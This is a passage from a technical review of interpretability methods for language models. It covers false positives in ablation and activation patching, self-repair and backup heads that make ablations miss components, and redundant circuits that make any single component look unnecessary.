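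On average, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the *same* task shared only 23%. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks do general work that all later computation depends on. Earlier researchers had taken shared components as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm, but that explanation is less natural when the tasks are addition and science questions.

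The random control is weak here because the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so no set from outside the circuit can have the same mix of components. Part of the measured necessity may therefore reflect that losing MLP blocks does more damage than losing heads. The results for the two Gemma models fit this explanation. EAP-IG's circuits were over 90% MLP blocks on average and scored 0.47 and 0.63 on necessity, while RelP's circuits were between 19% and 62% MLP blocks and scored only 0.11 and 0.08.

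Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For most tasks, this damaged the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt. For indirect object identification, ablating the neuron circuit did not reduce accuracy. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B that used learned features instead of neurons suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across sentences left accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's most important features made the right name at least 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ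 between sentences. Selecting only components that recur across prompts can therefore keep the general-purpose components and discard the ones that do the task.

### Damage done by the replacement value

Ablation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information that later components need, while spoofing inserts misleading information. In spoofing, the replacement value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the outputs of other components and produce internal states that never arose in training. An ablation score combines both kinds of damage, although only damage from deletion shows that the component's information mattered.

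To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with the constant that does the least harm across the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component's activation fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. Gradient descent finds $a^*$, starting from the component's average activation. Because $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular prompt.

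No replacement that ignores the prompt does less damage on average than the best constant, $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage than $a^*$. Taking the value from a randomly chosen prompt is equivalent to picking a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average over constants that are each at least as harmful as $a^*$.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ablating the median component with the optimal constant $a^*$ did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, and 18% as much as substituting a value from a random prompt. Since $a^*$ carries no information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute the additional damage under the other methods to spoofing. On this account, about nine-tenths of the median component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from replacing its output with zero specifically, rather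 than from losing the information it carried.

Optimal ablation makes false positives less likely in a necessity test, but it makes a sufficiency test easier to pass. On the indirect-object task, the best 1,000-edge circuit had 62% lower loss when optimal constants, rather than averages, replaced everything outside it. Li and Janson take this as evidence that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier measurements suggested. However, the constants are trained on the task, so they can supply anything useful on every prompt, such as a higher probability that the next word is a name, and the circuit has to supply only what varies between prompts.

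### The corrupted prompt and the metric

The choice of corrupted prompt can also change which components seem important. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the key words of a prompt with swapping those words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the importance of MLP blocks around layer 16, two to five times as high as the barely visible peak from swapping words.

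The peak also depends on restoring several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did when they located facts. Zhang and Nanda restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. The highest joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the highest sum, depending on how many layers they restored together. A high score for a group of layers therefore does not show that its middle layer is important by itself.

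In the indirect-object task, head 10 in layer 0 helps GPT-2 small detect that a name is repeated, but under noise it seemed to make the model worse. Noise also disrupted the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. On ordinary prompts, they give 58% of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention of the repeated name, that share fell to 26%, and 21% went to the first mention of the repeated name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, fully recovered the logit difference after word replacement but only 49% of it after noise. The noise had evidently damaged more than the signal the researchers meant to remove. On some arithmetic tasks, however, word replacement gave sharper peaks than noise.

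The results also depended on which word was corrupted. Patching found only one of the three name movers when the repeated name was replaced at its second mention, but almost every version of the method found all three when the two names at the start of the sentence were corrupted.

Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability instead of logit difference can hide a component that works against the right answer. Head 10 in layer 11 lowers the logit of the right name. But that name's probability in the corrupted run was only 3%, so patching could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Patching this head lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the 2.7 they required to detect a head.

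### Patching a direction that the model normally leaves unused

Researchers often look for a feature in one direction within a component's activation, since a component can represent several things at once. They can patch only the part of the activation that lies along that direction. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the component's activations on prompts A and B, and $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from A into B gives

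$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Patching along $v$ can change the model's answer only if the activations differ along $v$ and a change along $v$ can affect the output. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of $v$: a disconnected part, which varies between the prompts but cannot affect the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but hardly varies between prompts.

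In a longer preprint of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$. Only the third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units:

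1. The hidden values are $(5, 0, 5)$ for the first input and $(1, 0, 1)$ for the second.
2. The direction is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two sets of values differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along it, entirely because of the disconnected unit.
3. The patch adds $4/\sqrt{2}$ times $v$, which is $(2, 2, 0)$, so the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$.
4. The output is $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$.

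The patch produces exactly the output that the other input would give, even though the third unit keeps its original value. This happens because the difference in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP block in layer 8, which comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this block. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired answer. They searched for a representation of which name comes first in the sentence, both in the MLP block and in the residual stream after layer 8.

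| Patch | Fall in logit difference, MLP block | Fall in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A fall of over 100% in the logit difference means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. In the MLP block, patching one direction reduced the logit difference by almost half, while patching the whole activation slightly increased it. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the model learned.

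They obtained similar results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, and proved that any such patch has an equivalent edit to the block's weights that gives the same output at the patched word. Hase and colleagues found that researchers can change a fact by editing layers where tracing finds little of it. The equivalence could explain this finding, because the edit may open a dormant path instead of altering a stored fact.

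Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling these results illusions. They considered it an ordinary fact about a network's geometry that a representation will often lie partly in directions that later weights ignore. They argued that removing the disconnected part would also reject the direction of the third unit in the three-unit network, which carries the signal. That direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculated that patching along the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

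This result depends on using the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. When the remainder is rescaled to that length, the hidden values become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the network has a single output and the remainder of any direction that can affect it lies along the same line. We therefore can't use the three-unit network to check whether the test works. An MLP block in GPT-2 small writes to 768 dimensions, so the test can separate the two cases there.

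Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their 2023 preprint that several components often contribute to one signal, so a shift of nearly half is large for one component. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only produce one particular answer, and that researchers should test it on facts it was not trained on.

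Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment and agreed with the original paper that the MLP blocks carry almost no information about which name comes first. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

### Controls for each kind of false positive

A comparison with random components shows that the chosen ones matter more than most, but it does not detect any of these problems, each of which needs its own control.

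| Why a component might pass | Control |
|---|---|
| Its output is needed but nearly constant | Replace it with its values from other prompts for the same task |
| Most tasks need it | Ablate it on unrelated tasks, and ablate their circuits on this task |
| The replacement value does the damage | Repeat the test with average, resampled and optimal values |
| The corruption disrupts other components | Use a realistic corrupted prompt, and vary which word changes |
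| It works only together with neighbouring layers | Patch each layer separately |
| The patch opens a dormant path | Patch the whole component, and remove the disconnected part of the direction |

Failing a control usually narrows a claim instead of refuting it. Yavuz's neurons contribute to the model's margin on capital questions, but a researcher could not conclude that they store capitals.

The comparison tasks also need to be chosen carefully, because similar tasks can have overlapping circuits. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between the neuron circuits of most pairs of tasks, but the circuits for the easy and hard science questions did overlap. A researcher who compared only those two tasks could wrongly conclude that neuron circuits are not task-specific.

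## Components that take over when another is removed

A necessity test can also miss a component that carries the mechanism. One reason is that ablating a component changes the input to later components. If their response makes up for the loss, the behaviour survives and the researcher measures little or no effect.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Philosophers illustrate the problem with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead, so her throw fails the but-for test even though her rock broke the bottle.

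When one component takes over after another is removed, the case is one of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and holds back a second that would otherwise have produced it. This differs from a case where two causes act at the same moment and either would have been enough. Mueller classes several findings about language models as preemption, and writes that ablation would reveal the first cause but not the second, which appears only after the first is gone. That is right about the second cause, but ablation reveals the first only if the second doesn't fully replace it. If a backup component restores the whole behaviour, ablating either component alone changes nothing, so a search that removes one component at a time misses both.

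### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first clear case came from the indirect-object circuit, where three name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once to check whether they had overlooked any similar heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search with the name movers still ablated, eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now had a strong direct effect on the logits.

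The eight heads were already active in the intact model. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards it for working without them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect of ablating a layer is the change in the top token's logit when every other layer keeps its original output, and the total effect is the change when later layers' outputs can change too. For most layers and prompts, the total effect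 was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

The difference between the two measures the compensation. With the final normalisation held fixed, the total effect of ablating layer $m$ is

$$\text{TE}_m = \text{DE}_m + \sum_{l>m} \Delta \text{DE}_l$$

where $\text{DE}_m$ is the direct effect of the ablation and $\Delta \text{DE}_l$ is the change in what a later layer $l$ contributes to the logit. Suppose an attention layer contributes 2 to the logit, and later layers raise their contributions by 1.4 after a researcher ablates it. The direct effect is −2 and the total effect is −0.6, so the model has recovered 70% of the loss. This is about the proportion that McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation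 between prompts.

The compensation had two sources. In some cases a later attention layer increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. In others, late MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. The balance shifted with depth, and after an ablation at layer 23 almost all the compensation came from the MLP blocks lowering the logit less.

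### Self-repair after removing a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads, a less drastic intervention than ablating a whole layer. They tested several families of models on ordinary text rather than one chosen task. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

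Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. It was almost absent on some tokens, and on others it more than made up for the head's removal, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism or follow simple rules.

One mechanism they identified involves no component taking over. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains is scaled up. If nothing else responds,

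$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

In Pythia-160M, no attention head or MLP block comes after the last attention layer, so only the final normalisation can respond when a head in that layer is removed. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there. Zeroing one of these heads could even raise the correct token's logit where the head had been increasing it. Across models, they estimated that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, though they consider this figure rough.

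Another mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, after one head was ablated, the most active repairing neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the repairing neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

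Rushing and Nanda also tentatively explain why backups exist. Each layer may reduce whatever error remains in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer, so several heads can do the same job and the earliest usually does it. The backup name movers began copying names when they were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which supports this explanation. However, nothing seems to compensate for the removal of some basic heads, such as those that look at the previous word, which counts against it.

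### Measuring each component before and after the removal

Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers and then searching again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a general method. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of primary components. For every other component $u$, the method measures the effect of ablating $u$ twice, with $S$ running and with $S$ ablated, and scores the increase:

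$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_M$ denotes the model's logits after ablating the components in $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A component scores 0 if ablating it has the same effect with and without the primary set, however important the component is. A backup scores highly because ablating it has a larger effect once the primary set is gone.

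Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single components in the intact model can be unable to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their proof uses a small model with logits

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the contribution that the behaviour needs. The value of $q$ is 1 while the primary set is running and 0 after its removal. The backup's activation $b$ is 1 unless a researcher ablates it. An irrelevant component also has an activation of 1, but it does not appear in the formula.

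1. **Primary set running.** With $q=1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and neither does a small change to its activation. The same is true of the irrelevant component, so the two have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects.
2. **Primary set ablated.** With $q=0$, the bracket equals $b$. Ablating the backup now removes $w$, while ablating the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

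This shows that such a case is possible, but real backups may not be completely dormant. Gong and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small with 141 candidate heads, eight of which are documented backups. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head (0.5 for guessing).

| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head, name movers running | 0.603 |
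| Best gradient-based score, name movers running | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head, name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Increase in effect (Conditional Co-Ablation) | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity, no ablation | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, no ablation | 0.96 |

The last two rows limit what the proof shows. The intact model contains enough information to find these backups, but a researcher has to compare heads with the name movers or already know what a name mover does. The AUC also overstates how complete the recovery is, because most of the 133 other heads are easy to rule out. Only four of the eight backups were among the method's top eight heads. A variant that divides one effect by the other, instead of subtracting, placed all eight in the top 20.

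The controls are more persuasive. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers, changed the output by a similar amount and involved heads at a similar depth. When they used the 16 best matches as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method was responding specifically to the loss of the name movers. When they repeated the test with the normalisation factors fixed at their original values, the backups kept about 81% of their increase and the AUC rose to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result.

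To test whether the heads compensate, the researchers ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, while freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with widely varying results. The method's selection therefore included heads that contributed to the compensation but were not on the documented list.

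The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve further tests with four kinds of primary head, the scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method's heads improved a circuit for repeated sequences more than random heads did, but in only five of the eight did they improve it more than the model's next-strongest heads of the same type.

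Gong and colleagues also recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference, which fell from 2.57 to 2.29 when they set the name movers to zero:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backup heads supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest came from heads whose combined effect had counted against the correct name before the removal but no longer did afterward. These heads include the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

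### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is reduced opposition from later components. Suppose a later neuron always subtracts an amount proportional to an earlier signal. When a researcher removes the signal, the subtraction stops and the model seems to have repaired itself, although no backup has activated. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish this from a backup that activates only after a failure. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

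They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons. Giving these neurons their values from the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the model's margin for the right verdict. They then expressed any value $v$ that a researcher might assign to a core neuron as a dose:

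$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

On this scale, common ablations vary widely in strength. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron well past the value that signals falsehood. On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal. If the two values were 2.1 and 1.9 instead, zeroing would give doses of −20 and +20. Such variation would make self-repair look erratic even if every component followed a simple rule.

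Ahmad and colleagues next measured how 81 later parts of the models responded. Most of these parts were single neurons or directions within a component's output, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. A part's contribution $E_r$ is the margin lost when it takes its value from the partner statement, with the core held at the corresponding dose in both runs. Between −1 and 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

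$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the part contributes independently of the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is its response to the core's signal. A part with a negative slope contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 parts, and 52 of those were counterweights.

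A backup that stayed inactive until the signal disappeared would bend the line. To check for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½, where its predictions were typically within 9% of the part's range of response. They also ran the test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all with negative slopes.

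Other results also point to a gradual response. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, and the size of the backups' output rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added, even without any intervention. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the cancellation grew or shrank almost in proportion. But they did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups there.

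Unlike Rushing and Nanda, Ahmad and colleagues think self-repair has a single explanation. They also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of up to 30%. The two figures are compatible because the interventions were different. Removing a whole head tends to shorten the residual stream, while swapping the value of one or two neurons need not. The claim of a single explanation is harder to accept, because self-repair still occurs in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where no counterweight comes after the ablated head.

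The term "counterweight" also covers both components that oppose the right name and components that support it. Gong and colleagues describe a backup, head 6 in layer 10, whose direct contribution to the right name was +0.07 in the intact model and +0.21 without the name movers. If its response is linear, its slope is negative and it counts as a counterweight, although on this measure it supported the right name in both cases. The straight lines are therefore good evidence that these components do not switch on only after a failure, but weaker evidence that no component takes over another's work, because work can also shift gradually. The experiments with four models also cover only one task, at a single position in the prompt.

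### What an ablation with no effect means

If later components can compensate, a null result can arise in at least three situations. In the invented example below, a head contributes either 0 or +2 to the logit difference, and one later component may respond to its removal.

| Situation | Head, intact | Later component, intact | Later component, head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
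| Backup | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Full cancellation | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Ablating the head leaves the logit difference unchanged in all three cases, but two further experiments separate them:

| Situation | Ablate head, later component free | Ablate head, later component frozen | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant head | No change | No change | No change |
| Backup | No change | Falls by 2 | Falls by 2 |
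| Full cancellation | No change | Falls by 2 | No change |

Freezing the later component shows that the head was doing something in the intact run. It cannot show whether the head's contribution affected the answer, because if the later component cancels the head's output, the frozen version keeps subtracting a signal that is no longer there. Ablating both components answers that question. If the later component is a backup, ablating both removes their support for the answer. If it fully cancels the head, the pair contributed nothing overall, so ablating both makes no difference.

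A null result therefore shows that the output did not depend on the component, given how the rest of the model could respond, but the component may still have been active and helped produce the output. In the backup case, the head was a cause of the answer in the unmodified run, just as Suzy's rock broke the bottle. Denying this would mean attributing the answer to a component that contributed nothing until a researcher intervened. With full cancellation, the head affected the later component but made no net difference to the answer through this pair.

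By this standard, the name movers in GPT-2 small were causes of the right answer. They contributed 2.52 directly to a logit difference of 2.57. Gong and colleagues found that ablating them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as expected if each group can partly replace the other. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so this is not a case of pure preemption.

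Compensation is usually partial, and Rushing and Nanda think this limits the harm to circuit research. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head will often stand out even if ablation understates its effect. This reasoning fails when compensation is complete, or when it is much greater for one head than for another.

However, freezing puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself, because the later outputs were computed from a signal that is now missing. Freezing every later component can also remove an early head's real influence along with the compensation, since the head may act only through later heads. To avoid this, researchers would need to freeze only the suspected backups and let the rest of the model respond.

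## Behaviours with more than one sufficient set of components

A behaviour can also survive the removal of any single component because several sets of components each produce it at the same time. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house destroyed by a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike. Either alone would have destroyed the house, so neither was necessary, yet both played a causal role. Overdetermining causes are all fully active from the start, whereas a backup component has most of its effect only after an ablation.

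### Why ablation misses simultaneous causes

In 2024 Mueller argued that ablation systematically misses simultaneous causes that are each sufficient for a behaviour. For example, two neurons might each activate a third strongly enough to produce the behaviour. If the third neuron's output levels off at that point, the two together activate it barely more than either does alone. Ablating one then changes almost nothing, so a search that tests neurons one at a time misses both. Backup components are easier to find because a researcher can ablate the components found in a first search and then search again. With simultaneous causes, the first search may find nothing to ablate.

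Mueller recommended searching over sets of components, and activating components where they are normally inactive as well as ablating them where they are active. Mueller also cautioned researchers who might accept missing a few components for a faster search that the omissions would be biased if networks encode some kinds of feature redundantly more often than others.

Mueller wrote that simultaneous overdetermination had "not yet been attested" in large language models. Researchers can prune much of a neural network without much loss, which shows that redundancy is common. But when several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference that ablation can detect.

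A year later, Chen, Yang and colleagues found evidence at the level of single connections in their work on gates in GPT-2 small. Removing one of two OR edges hardly changed the receiver's effect on the output, but removing both eliminated it. Both edges must therefore have been carrying a usable signal all along. A backup cannot explain the result, because cutting an edge changes only the receiver's input, and the component that sends the other signal computes exactly what it did before.

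Here, one component's contribution is overdetermined, but the model's answer may depend on many such contributions. To show that a whole behaviour is overdetermined, researchers would need to find two separate sets of components, both active in the normal run, each of which sustains the behaviour when the other is removed.

### Every circuit in a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the sufficient circuits in networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (exactly one of two inputs). They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates whose values matched the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit.

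The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the researchers counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, though they were only three neurons wide.

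Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from toy networks. They also count two circuits as different even if they differ by only one connection, so the 85 circuits are not 85 independent causes of the output. The test deletes everything outside the circuit, so it shows what each circuit can do by itself, but not which circuits matter when the whole network runs.

### Two subgraphs of GPT-2 small

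Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for separate circuits in a language model. (This is a different team from the one that studied gates.) They gave each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges an on-off switch and trained the switches by gradient descent, setting every switched-off edge to zero. After finding one subgraph, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

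$$\text{loss} = P_{\text{wrong}} + a\,P_{\text{size}} + b\,P_{\text{rest}} + c\,P_{\text{reuse}}$$

The four terms penalise wrong answers from the subgraph alone, many edges, good performance by the rest of the model, and overlap with earlier subgraphs. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ scale the last three terms.

On the indirect-object task, the method found a subgraph A with 1,158 edges and a subgraph B with 1,289. Both predicted the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points gave perfect subgraphs that overlapped by 18.5%. The method also found pairs of accurate subgraphs on eight other test sets, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%.

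The subgraphs differ mostly in the connections between their nodes. Each uses around 70% of the model's nodes, and 64% of the nodes that appear in either subgraph appear in both.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the task, all "present and active during standard model operation". The behaviour would then be overdetermined, and should survive the removal of any one mechanism. Their own scores count against this, because removing either subgraph stops the behaviour. Removing A leaves 93% of B's edges and the rest of the model in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing B leaves 92% of A's edges, and accuracy falls to 45.8%.

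Both subgraphs may depend on some of the 96 edges they share, and they must if adding edges never stops a working subgraph from working. The model fails without A, so no set of edges entirely outside A can be sufficient, and B must share something essential with A. If adding edges can instead stop B from working, B would be sufficient only while a researcher holds the other 96% of the edges at zero, which never happens when the model runs normally. Either way, A and B are not two causes that would each be enough in the unmodified model.

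The training objective makes this outcome likely because it penalises any subgraph whose removal leaves the model able to do the task. If the model had two fully redundant mechanisms, it could still do the task after losing either one, so the objective would penalise each of them and the search would select against overdetermination.

A stricter test of sufficiency would help to show whether the model normally uses a subgraph like A. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes one for pieces of a model's weight matrices, in which every set that includes the important pieces should reproduce the model's output, not only those pieces alone. Since there are too many sets to test, the method turns the other pieces down by random amounts, and also by amounts optimised to cause the largest error. The equivalent for A would be to restore many different selections of the other 31,000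 edges and check that the answers stay right.

### What twenty searches had in common

Chen and colleagues then ran the indirect-object search 20 times with the overlap penalty and 20 times with only the random starting point changing.

| | Random starts | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in all 20 subgraphs | 20 | 11 |
| Edges in at least one subgraph | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Average edges per subgraph | 987 | 929 |
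| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Average accuracy of the rest of the model | 45.6% | 45.9% |

The shrinking intersection looks more like evidence that the subgraphs share a small core, though they take it as evidence that the subgraphs do not converge on one. Three random subgraphs of this size would share fewer than one edge on average, so 11 edges shared by all 20 cannot be a coincidence, especially when the objective discourages reuse. The intersection reached 11 edges on the sixteenth search and lost none in the last four. An 11-edge intersection also answered over 90% of prompts correctly by itself, while the rest of the model did little better than chance.

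Within this core, Chen and colleagues found three edges that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. The edges form a chain from the input to the MLP block in layer 0, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%. Removing any two reduced it to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and removing all three reduced it to 31.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is individually indispensable.

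The scores match those of a circuit that needs any two of three inputs, but the edges form a chain. Cutting one edge of a chain already stops the signal, so a second cut should make no further difference. Here the second cut accounts for almost the whole drop in score. The edges must therefore also affect the answer by other routes, or replacing values with zeros must itself lower the score.

An accuracy of 31% suggests that something is pushing the model towards the wrong name. If the removal had only deleted information about the names, the model would be right about half the time.

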